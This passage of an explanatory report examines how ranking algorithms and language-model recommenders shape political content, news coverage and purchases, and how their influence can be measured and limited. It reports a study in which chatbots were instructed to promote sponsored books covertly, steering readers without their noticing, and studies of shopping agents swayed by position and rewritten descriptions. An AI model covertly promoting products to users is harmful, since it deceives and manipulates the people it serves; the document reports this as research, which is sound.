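Newspapers adjusted their politics to their readers long before algorithms ranked feeds. Shen cites a 2010 study by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that American print newspapers chose their slant in response to what readers wanted. Audience demand could also explain much of the evidence from 2018. Spanish parties may have attacked their opponents because voters enjoy attacks, and people chose to argue under BuzzFeed's post about race.

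To separate the two explanations, Shen built a model in which users decide whether to comment on or share a post, the algorithm decides who sees it, and newspapers decide whether to add slant to the print headline. According to the estimates, readers like posts that match their politics and also respond to surprises, such as a conservative post from a liberal paper. But before 2022, the algorithm made the reward for slant roughly three times what it would have been from readers' preferences alone. The newspapers cared about views and gave no detectable weight to comments and shares.

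| Change to the algorithm in the model | Reduction in the extra online slant |
|---|---|
| No weight on predicted engagement | 16% |
| No direct weight on slant | 90% |
| Neither | 100% |

These percentages are shares of the largest reduction the model allows. The 100% figure is almost true by definition, because newspapers in the model aim only for views, and adding slant gains them none when the algorithm ignores both slant and engagement.

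The other two rows are more surprising because, if the estimates are right, most of the problem came from a direct preference for slanted posts and only a small part from ranking for comments and shares. Facebook's engineers need not have written such a preference into the algorithm. The estimate captures anything that made slanted posts more visible than their predicted comments and shares would justify, which could include clicks or other signals missing from Shen's data. The 90% therefore depends on how the model divides the effect between readers and the algorithm, but the before-and-after comparison does not.

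Altay (2026), in *Disinformation in practice*, surveyed 106 French practitioners who fight disinformation in the armed forces, government, regulators, civil society and the media. They mostly blamed platforms and amplification instead of public demand. Their experience is some evidence for this view, but they see what spreads under the current ranking and can't observe what the same public would have spread under another.

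The two explanations also overlap. A ranking built on engagement responds to demand, but it measures that demand by clicks and comments. A politician who adapts to such a ranking is therefore responding mostly to the people who react most, who are often not typical of the audience.

### Which issues people think about

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people consider important. Researchers distinguish two levels, which *Information Cocoons on Social Media* (2024) summarises as telling people "what to think about" and "how to think about" it. A newspaper that puts immigration on its front page every day works at the first level. If it always presents immigration as a matter of crime, it also works at the second.

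*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research, concludes that a topic's prominence depends increasingly on how well it attracts engagement and less on its civic importance. This is plausible, but researchers have measured only parts of the process.

The most direct evidence about the public comes from the 2023 experiment on X, where turning on the algorithmic feed led people to give higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Platforms can also make politics as a whole more or less visible. In Shen's data on posts by major outlets and news influencers, news stories' share of views fell from 61% before May 2022 to 34% afterwards, while their share of posts fell only from 64% to 57%. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also attributes news's loss of visibility to Facebook's ranking.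 Neither finding shows that Facebook's users came to see politics as less important.

The best evidence on newsrooms comes from France. *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media* (Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, 2022) tests whether a story's popularity on Twitter, before any outlet has covered it, leads to more coverage. The researchers collected about 70% of all tweets in French and the online output of 200 news outlets. Their results cover August to November 2018, with 531 million tweets and 3,904 news stories that broke on Twitter first.

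Important stories attract both tweets and journalists, which makes it hard to tell whether the tweets themselves lead to coverage. The researchers therefore looked for differences in popularity that came from luck. A tweet by a well-connected user tends to travel further, and any tweet may travel less far when Twitter is busy with something else. They accounted for each of these influences separately and used only the interaction between the two. They assume, but can't prove, that this interaction affects coverage only by changing how many people see the tweet.

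By this estimate, a 50% increase in tweets about a story led the average outlet to publish more articles about it, with the increase equal to 17% of the mean. The effect was larger at outlets whose journalists used Twitter more, and at those with no paywall or a soft one. The size of the effect deserves some caution because the simple correlation between tweets and total coverage is only 3.1% of the mean, even though important stories should inflate it by attracting more of both.

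Readers did not seem to share the journalists' interest. Articles about stories that had become popular by luck got no more shares on Facebook, which the researchers used as a proxy for audience size. This counts against the idea that outlets were simply giving people what they wanted. Editors may have misjudged public demand by relying on Twitter, whose users are not typical news readers.

The study measures the effect of popularity, whatever its source. A ranking algorithm influences which tweets become popular, so it probably affects what newspapers cover, but this is an inference. Ranking may have played no part in some well-known cases. Marques Pereira, in *Trumping the News*, found that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC covered Donald Trump's tweets within minutes, and journalists hardly needed an algorithm to find the president's posts.

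Most of the evidence that ranking changes politicians' positions is still what European parties told Facebook, and nobody in that account checked the parties' manifestos or votes.

### Why changing a few feeds misses this

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of politicians' posts would be attacks if no platform ranked by engagement. With ranking, politicians learn to write more attacks, and the share rises to 20%. The algorithm also favours attacks when it selects from these posts, so they make up 25% of the algorithmic feed.

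A researcher now moves 10,000 randomly chosen users to a chronological feed. Attacks make up 20% of the posts they see and 25% of those the control group sees, so the experiment measures an effect of five percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 15 points, but the other ten cancel out because both groups read posts by politicians who have already adapted. The politicians have no reason to change back, because 10,000 users are a tiny part of their audience.

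AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes an experiment with the same limit. For three months, researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users, and found no measurable effect on beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation. This is useful evidence about how such content affects the people who see it, but not about how the publishers would respond if they lost 70% of their audience everywhere.

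Researchers can measure the effect on supply only if the ranking changes for most of a producer's audience and they record what the producer makes before and after. Garz and Szucs and Shen came close by using changes that Facebook made for everyone, with print as the comparison. A change in one country would be better, because its politicians and newspapers depend mainly on readers there, and politicians and newspapers in similar countries could serve as controls. Hagey and Horwitz report that around 2020, in a few countries including Ethiopia and Myanmar, Facebook was reducing the boost it gave to posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook could have tested the claims that Polish and Spanish parties had made the year before by comparing what parties and publishers posted in those countries and elsewhere.

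## Recommendations ranked or written by language models

Newspapers and political parties adapted to rankings based on clicks, comments and shares. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also rank items by what they are about.

Suppose a streaming service adds a short documentary about a lighthouse keeper. Matrix factorisation has little basis for recommending the film until some people have watched it. A language model can use the synopsis to match the film to a subscriber who likes films about solitary work. The subscriber can also type "something short and not sad", and the model can return one title with a reason for choosing it, whereas an older system would show rows of titles.

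### How far the platforms have moved

A traditional recommender identifies each video by an arbitrary number. A "semantic ID" is a short code computed from the video's content, so the system has information about the video before anyone has watched it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and the Chinese video app Kuaishou feed such codes into their ranking systems, with better results for new items. According to *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), YouTube's ranking model uses the codes of the candidate video, the video on screen and the videos in the user's history.

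A language model can also learn these codes as if they were words, then use a person's viewing history to predict the code of the next video. *PLUM* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Google has launched at YouTube. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes another, which Snapchat uses as one of its sources of candidate videos. Kuaishou has tested a model that picks a video and writes the phone notification advertising it. The 14-day test, described in *PushDualGen* (2026), covered about 150 million users, half of whom got the new system.

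*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built by Netflix that reads viewing histories as text. The system writes out what a subscriber has watched, along with details such as the device and the time of day. It keeps long plays and thumbs-up ratings in full, condenses binge-watching and drops very short plays. These and other cuts shortened the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy. The model then scores every title in the catalogue at once, so it can't recommend a film that Netflix doesn't have. Language models without extra training for this task tend to invent titles and recommend too many global hits.

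In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new language-model ranker beat the existing one by 0.006% on the company's core measure. The gain is statistically significant but tiny, so the test mainly shows that a language model can match a mature system. The new ranker needed only about a fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing one in its final stage of training, but that doesn't count an earlier stage in which it learned about Netflix's catalogue and subscribers.

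X's newer ranker is a language model only in its architecture. X explains in documentation updated in May 2026 that it adapted the code of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranker predicts reactions from the user's record of likes, replies and shares, while a separate service examines posts to detect spam and sort them into categories. X still scores posts by a weighted sum of the predicted reactions, so rewarding replies causes the same problem as in the old system, however accurately the new one predicts them.

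X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. This makes the ranking harder to inspect. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it may appear. In Wiedemann's reading, earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. If a transformer learned such a preference from data, it would not appear in any line of code.

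### Adding a reason

YouTube Music has tested how much difference a written reason makes on its "Your daily discover" shelf, which suggests music by artists the listener hasn't played. The standard version already gave short reasons from templates, such as "For Fans of" followed by an artist's name. In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini read each person's full listening history, suggest new artists and write a personal reason for each. Some of the suggested artists did not exist, so the system checked every name against a database before showing it.

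In a two-week experiment, engagement with the shelf rose by 22% (margin of error 17 to 28%). The researchers then switched off parts of the system separately. Removing the written reasons reduced engagement almost as much as removing everything, while removing the new suggestions made no clear difference. This fits the MovieLens finding that recommendations work largely by giving people information.

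The reasons may not explain why a song was recommended, because the system also attached them to songs that YouTube's older models had picked. A listener might read about a link to their favourite singer when an older model had picked the song on a different basis. The 22% applies only to one shelf, not to all listening. That shelf reached the top three positions on the home page more often after the change, which may have added to the effect.

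### Re-ranking YouTube's sidebar

In the bot experiment, YouTube's recommendations were milder than what heavy viewers of far-right videos went on to watch. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that would still be true if a language model ordered the same suggestions.

The researchers started with the viewing histories of 128 American adults, recorded in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts replayed the histories and collected the top 30 suggestions beside each video. The researchers divided the histories into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept those in which at least five of the ten videos and at least five of the 30 suggestions were about politics or society. This left 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

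GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 each received summaries of the ten videos and the 30 suggestions. Under one prompt, the models had to rank the suggestions only by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. Under a second, they also had to offer a wider range of topics and views and rank conspiratorial or extreme political videos lower.

The researchers added a baseline that takes no instructions. It turns each video into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and ranks the suggestions by how similar they are to what the person has watched, giving recent videos more weight. If the language models only matched content, they should behave much like this baseline.

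The table covers only right-leaning viewers, because the data included too few left-leaning sessions with problematic videos. Each figure is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above one of another kind, so 0.5 means the ranking neither favours nor penalises that kind.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Embedding baseline | Language models, matching only | Language models, second prompt |
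|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Sharing the viewer's political lean | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.13–0.24 lower than with matching only |
| Extreme or conspiratorial | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

When language models reordered YouTube's suggestions to fit a viewer's history more closely, the suggestions also fit the viewer's politics more closely. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved extreme and conspiratorial videos up too, raising these videos' share of the top five suggestions, weighted by position, from 20% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear increase. A language model that reorders YouTube's suggestions may therefore not keep them as mild as YouTube's own ranking does.

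The embedding baseline promoted extreme and conspiratorial videos even more than the language models did, so the cause is probably content matching, which any system that can interpret content can do. Unlike the baseline, a language model can follow an instruction to stop promoting such videos. With the second prompt, all three models ranked them lower than YouTube does. The models lost much of their gain in relevance but still matched viewers' topics slightly better than YouTube's order did.

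Further tests used made-up histories to separate the effect of topic from that of politics. On abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos on the same topic as the history near the top, even when they came from the opposing side. On elections, they favoured videos from the viewer's own side, although the prompt didn't mention politics. When every video was on the same topic, all the systems favoured the side that matched the history. For moderately right-wing histories, they tended to rank strongly right-wing videos highest on immigration and elections, but not on abortion.

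No viewer saw these rankings, so the study measures what a language model would put first, not what people would watch. Human judges found only 62% of the videos that software had labelled extreme or conspiratorial to be problematic, and the study doesn't separate the two kinds. The models could only reorder YouTube's 30 suggestions, so a language model that also chose the videos to rank might have a larger effect.

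### Agents that choose for the buyer

A buying agent picks the product for the user instead of only recommending it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on a mock shopping site, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and tags. The table shows how such changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

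| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the site | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Like human shoppers, language models are influenced by a product's position, but the pattern depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. The top left corner raised the product's share by only half as much. Instructions to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which persisted when the agents got a plain text list instead of a web page. Paying for a top place can therefore still benefit a seller, even though the "Sponsored" tag reduces sales somewhat. These models date from 2025, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026),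 an audit of newer shopping agents, also found a strong bias towards options that come first.

Sellers can adapt to these agents, much as newspapers adapted to Facebook. Allouah and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so the gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

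*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people. Each chose between two similar products, sometimes with a line of text such as "This product is a best seller!" under one of them. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points among people and by up to 81 points among the models. Preferring the better-rated of two similar products is sensible, but some models did so almost every time, even when their ratings differed only slightly.

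Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are more biased than people on every measure. Their figures support this for ratings but not for the lines of text, which raised a product's chances by 9.9 points among people. Nine of the 17 models responded less to the text when given the same pairs. Most models became much more sensitive when the products had identical ratings and prices, but the researchers didn't test people under those conditions. The human group was also small.

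Users' stated preferences had a very large effect on the models' choices. When the researchers told the models that the user distrusted experts, expert endorsements lost almost all their influence. When told that the user valued expert endorsements, the models followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. An agent can respond to one sentence about what somebody wants, whereas a feed has to infer it from months of behaviour. But the agent may apply that sentence far more rigidly than the user intended.

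Allouah and colleagues also found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never chose others. Feeds based on popularity have a similar effect, but Netflix's personalised system spreads viewing more widely. An agent with no information about its user has no basis for tailoring its choices. An update to the model can also move many sales from one product to another, even when the products and buyers stay the same.

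### Whether people follow the answer

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people follow a conversational recommendation more than a ranked list. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

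| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Share of suspected promotions that were truly sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

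The last column counts readers who noticed no promotion as zero. The difference between the first two rows is the best direct evidence on the effect of the conversational format itself. It is small enough to be due to chance, though the margin of error still allows for an effect of about ten percentage points. Instructing the chatbot to sell produced the large increase. A ranked list can place a rival product low, but a chatbot can also criticize it. The chatbots wrote more about sponsored books and added caveats to the others, and readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of these caveats.

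About a third of the readers preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar, with no clear difference between the groups. The chatbots changed which books people chose without making them value their choices noticeably less. But the books were cheap and the task took about 11 minutes. Platforms' experience with feeds also doesn't help much in predicting what happens next, because a feed gets feedback from every post a user skips, while an assistant may never get any about whether somebody enjoyed the book.

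Many other tests of AI product advice don't involve consumers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most send researchers' own questions directly to a model rather than through the apps shoppers use.

*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed people who had agreed to share their conversations with AI assistants and their web browsing. The researchers work for Scrunch AI, whose data cover 20 large online shops. When an assistant named a specific product at a shop the person hadn't visited that week, the person opened that product's page within a day 2.07% of the time. The figure was 0.02% in comparable earlier weeks. On days when these people opened any product page at the shop, 44% saw a product from the answer they had received, while 1.5% saw one from a similar answer given to somebody else.

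The match is striking, but only about 2 in 100 answers were followed by such a visit. People who ask an assistant about a product may be about to look for it anyway, and the researchers couldn't see what anyone bought. People also didn't simply accept the single answer, since they looked at two or more products in 31% of their visits after an answer, compared with 26% of their other visits.

Only 11% of visits after a recommendation came through the assistant's link, and more than half followed a web search. A shop's records would credit many of these visits to the search engine. Netflix's 80% figure, by contrast, overstates the influence of recommendations.

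## How the influence can be measured

A shop's traffic records and Netflix's 80% figure show how people reached something, but not what they would have done otherwise. To measure a feed's influence, researchers must compare it with an alternative feed or system, called the counterfactual baseline.

### Compared with what?

Suppose an algorithmic feed shows a user 30 angry political posts a week. The table gives invented figures for what she would see under four alternatives.

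| Baseline | Angry posts a week | Measured influence of the current feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20 | 10 more |
| The most popular posts for everyone | 45 | 15 fewer |
| Last year's algorithm | 28 | 2 more |
| No account on the platform | 5 | 25 more |

All four answers are correct. A user choosing between two settings needs the first, an engineer deciding whether to keep an update needs the third, and a parent deciding whether a child should have an account needs the fourth. The Netflix estimates also depend on the comparison. The current recommender concentrates viewing slightly more than random titles would, but spreads it out much more than a popularity list would.

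A chronological feed is the usual baseline for social media, but it can include posts from accounts that the algorithm led people to follow, as the 2023 experiment on X suggested. Comparing the two feeds therefore leaves out the algorithm's effect on whom people follow.

Having no platform is the hardest baseline to define, because people who leave a platform spend the time on something else. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, users spent more time on sites such as Reddit. Somebody paid to leave X might read a newspaper or open TikTok, so the measured effect of leaving would include the effect of the replacement.

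### What each method can observe

Platforms can run the most powerful experiments because their engineers can change the ranking for millions of people, on phones as well as computers, and record everything those people see and click. They can also measure the combined effect of many small updates by withholding them from a group of users, called a holdback. But the logs don't record people's opinions, and the company decides what to test and publish. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out that companies rarely disclose these experiments and that outsiders can't repeat them.

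Researchers can test a feed's influence without the company's permission by paying people to switch to an existing setting, as in the 2023 experiment on X. They can compare only the feeds the company offers, and they have to check that participants stay on the assigned one.

Researchers can use a browser extension to test rankings that no platform offers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X this way, in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. The extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform sent, then reordered, removed or added posts. It worked only on desktop computers, but people do most of their social media reading on phones, so many participants probably saw the ordinary feed for much of the day.

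Automated accounts, such as the bots used to test YouTube and TikTok, show how a system responds to behaviour. Because they have no opinions, they cannot show whether recommendations change what people think.

Donated data, such as viewing histories that volunteers share, can cover years of real use, including on phones. They show what people saw and did, but nobody assigned the feeds at random, so a feed full of football may reflect the algorithm's influence or the user's existing interest in football. Donors are also unlikely to be typical users.

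Structural models, such as those fitted to Netflix viewing and to newspapers' Facebook posts, use equations to describe how people choose and how the system ranks. Researchers can then calculate what would happen under a ranking that nobody has tried. The answer depends on the equations, so the best evidence for such a model is that it correctly predicts the result of a real experiment. The Netflix team tested its model this way, using its boosted categories.

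### Building feeds on an open platform

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets outsiders replace parts of the service. Anyone can write a feed that selects and orders posts, build an alternative app, or run a service that labels posts, for example as spam. These parts work together through a shared set of technical rules called the AT Protocol, and users can try them without losing their accounts or contacts.

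Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that this makes a new kind of experiment possible. They illustrate it with a planned test of warning labels on misinformation. A labelling service would identify the posts, and a modified app would show the warnings to only some participants. The app could also record how long people looked at a post and what drafts they abandoned, which Bluesky's public data don't include. If a participant reposted misinformation, the app would only appear to send it, to avoid spreading it further. That protects other users but makes the setting less realistic, since no friend could reply to the repost.

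The researchers used their own judgment to rate seven kinds of experiment on nine properties, including realism, control and independence from the platform. Experiments on open platforms are highly realistic, and they offer more independence than platform-run tests and more control than most other work on live networks. They score poorly on ease of use, because a team has to build and maintain working software, and on keeping the treatment from spreading between users.

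On Bluesky, researchers can publish their ranking code and keep it fixed for the whole experiment, which is a large advantage for studying feeds. But participants have to opt in, Bluesky has far fewer users than the largest networks, and people recruited from elsewhere may have no friends there. The results also describe the researchers' own feed, so they can show that a certain way of ranking has an effect, but not how TikTok's ranking affects its users.

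### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a platform could change what people do by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here f is a change the platform could make, and N is the number of people. What person u does now is z(u), and what she would do after the change is z_f(u). The distance might be the difference in minutes spent watching sport. E averages over chance, Σ adds up over all the people, and "max" picks the change with the largest result. (Strictly, it is a supremum, the limit that the possible changes approach.)

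Suppose a video platform could make one of two changes. The first would lead every user to watch two more minutes of sport a day. The second would lead half its users to watch ten more minutes and the other half ten fewer. The second change has an average effect of zero, but it shifts each user's viewing by ten minutes, so the platform's performative power is at least ten minutes. An experiment that compared only group averages would miss this shift. A measured average effect is therefore a lower bound on performative power, because opposite movements cancel out and the platform could make changes that nobody has tested.

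The formula can also be applied to creators, with the distance measuring how much their videos change. In a theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that competition and outside options reduce performative power, while the ability to personalise increases it for a monopoly. They also prove that a company with little performative power can do almost as well by predicting people's existing behaviour as by steering them. A company with high performative power could steer people but may not have done so.

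*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this influence in online search. The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people used from September 2023 to January 2024. At each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. This added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

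Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks, but the result Google had originally ranked first got more clicks there than the others, so relevance still mattered.

The researchers chose these changes because of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and displaying its own service in prominent boxes. On searches with a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding boxes and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain because these searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

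To illustrate what this could mean for a rival, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suppose that a site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it is in one of the top two places. They lower the 66% by a fifth to allow for a weaker effect in second place:

0.80 × 0.70 × (0.80 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. The study also assumes that rearranging the results of one search did not affect how people behaved in the next. If Google permanently put worse results first, users might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine, which could shrink the effect.

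### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups:

people per group ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of passing it. Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,090 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, a quarter as large, requires sixteen times as many, about 17,400.

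Surveying people before the experiment can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Most of the differences in how people feel about a political party existed before the study, and researchers can subtract the part that the first survey predicts. If r is the correlation between people's answers before and after, the required number falls to (1 − r²) times the original.

| Effect | No baseline survey | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
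|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 820 | 390 | 210 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 13,100 | 6,300 | 3,300 |

Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Without baseline surveys, a study with two equal groups would have needed about 43,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. The researchers detected it with 9,386 people by comparing changes in the same people over time and combining all five rankings into one treatment group, but the result was only just significant.

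The same calculation helps interpret null results. The 2020 Facebook experiments had a margin of error of about ±0.03 SD for affective polarization, so they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.043 SD but would have missed one of 0.027 SD more often than not. Their null results are therefore compatible with the small effect that Stray and colleagues found, even before accounting for differences in how the experiments changed feeds.

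Small studies that find an effect may exaggerate its size. Piccardi and colleagues, who used pilot studies to choose their sample size, found that moving hostile posts down made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party. Given their margin of error, only an estimate of about two points or more could be statistically significant. If the true effect were one point, the experiment would have detected it about one time in six, and the estimate would then have been at least twice the true effect. Their second experiment found the opposite result, which makes it less likely that the first was due to chance, but the second estimate may also be exaggerated.

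The number of outcomes researchers test also matters. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result but only about a 1% chance of three or more. So the rankings probably had some effect, although any one of the three results could still be due to chance.

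### What larger samples cannot fix

A larger sample narrows the margin of error around whatever an experiment measures, but it can't correct a comparison that leaves something out.

Effects can spread between users, as they did in Facebook's voting experiment, so comparing two groups can understate them. When people influence one another, a measured effect is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on performative power, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023). Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone, but their experiment couldn't test this.

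One remedy is to assign whole towns or countries to each version of a feed, but the sample size is then the number of places. With 20 countries in each group, the formula shows that an effect must be about 0.89 standard deviations, based on the variation between countries, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Baseline data would help, but the number of countries limits the sample even for a platform with a billion users.

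Slow changes are hard to measure because participants drop out. The experiment by Stray and colleagues collected 16,823 survey responses at sign-up, 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in January. The researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed, but a ten-year study at that rate would have almost nobody left. The researchers think six months was long enough to capture the lasting effect, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. That may be true of habits, such as how often people open an app, but it is less convincing for political loyalties or for teenagers who grow up with a feed. A platform could keep a holdback running for years, but the people in it would have an increasingly outdated service.

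The algorithm can also change during a study, as Facebook's did in 2020. In most field experiments, the control group gets whatever ranking the company is using that day, so researchers may be comparing their feed with an unknown mixture of rankings. More participants would make the estimate more precise, but researchers would still need a dated record of the company's changes to interpret it.

### Access to platform data under EU law

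Platforms hold much of the missing information, including what each user saw and when the ranking changed. Their data has become harder to access in recent years. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal route to this information. It applies to platforms and search engines with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes harm to elections, fundamental rights and children.

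Article 40(12) lets researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that refuse requests by reading "systemic risk" narrowly. The data researchers receive also differ from what ordinary users see, which is a serious problem for measuring exposure.

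Article 40(4) covers internal data and has stricter conditions. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests in the work, and meet data security standards, but they don't have to be based in the EU. They must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles most of the large platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

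If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" on the researcher's behalf. The platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data and can suggest conditions for access, but the regulator decides the final conditions under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex.

This route opened in October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and obtained no data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still had not approved any requests and that the platforms' data catalogues were superficial so far, according to a summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns,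 2026).

Money is another obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long application for that data.

Article 40 lets researchers request data but doesn't let them change anybody's feed. The most useful data for measuring influence may therefore be the results of experiments that platforms have already run. Researchers asked for these results when the Commission was drawing up the rules. No request had been approved by September, so it is still unclear whether regulators will consider such results necessary for studying a systemic risk.

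## Limiting the influence through the design of the ranking

One way to limit a recommender's influence is to penalise shifts in users' preferences, but researchers have so far tested such penalties only on simulated users. Real feeds have run simpler designs that reward things other than engagement or let users adjust the ranking.

### Approval from both sides

Bridging is ranking that favours items valued by people on opposing sides. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe its goal as more understanding and trust across divides, which doesn't require people to agree. The most common version, "diverse approval", sorts users into groups that usually disagree, based on a survey or their past reactions, and predicts what share of each group would approve of a post. It then combines the predictions so that enthusiasm on one side can't make up for dislike on the other. The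 simplest way is to score each post by its lowest approval in any group, a rule that *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement.

Suppose 80% of a town's users support a charge for driving into the centre and 20% oppose it. The approval figures are invented.

| Post | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average over all users | Lower of the two groups |
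|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the charge's opponents | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| Explanation of what the charge would pay for | 65% | 55% | 63% | 55% |
| Cat video | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack above the explanation, because supporters outnumber opponents. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval figures reverses the order. The cat video ranks first either way, which is a known weakness of bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that a platform could raise its bridging scores by promoting puppy videos without improving political discussion. A platform can avoid this by applying the rule only to political posts.

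The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff that uses the feature's original name, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

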